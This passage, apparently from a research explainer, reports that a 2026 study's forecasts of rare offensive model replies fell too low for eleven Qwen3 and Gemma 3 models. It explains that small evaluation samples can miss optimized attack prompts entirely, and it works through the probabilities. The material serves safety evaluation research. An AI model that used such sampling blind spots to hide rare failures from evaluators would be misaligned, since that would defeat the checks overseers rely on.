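The method did much worse in a test on other models. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, used real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, including Qwen3 from 0.6B to 32B and Gemma 3 from 270M to 27B. The error had no trend with model size. In Gemma 3, the forecast was too low by a factor of 55 at 270M, 5 at 1B and 246 at 27B.

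One reason for such errors is that a small sample can miss an entire kind of dangerous prompt. In another experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum set the share of optimized attacks at 0.32% of prompts. At that rate, a sample of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing no attacks, while a deployment with 891 prompts has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the sample contains none, the fitted line describes only ordinary prompts, however well it fits them.

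To forecast a larger model's rare failures in wide use, researchers would have to extrapolate across both model size and number of prompts. They could start by fitting the line separately for each Qwen3 model and testing whether its slope and height at the smaller sizes predict those at 32B. The irregular errors in Gemma 3 suggest this will be difficult, at least with samples small enough to miss the most dangerous prompts.
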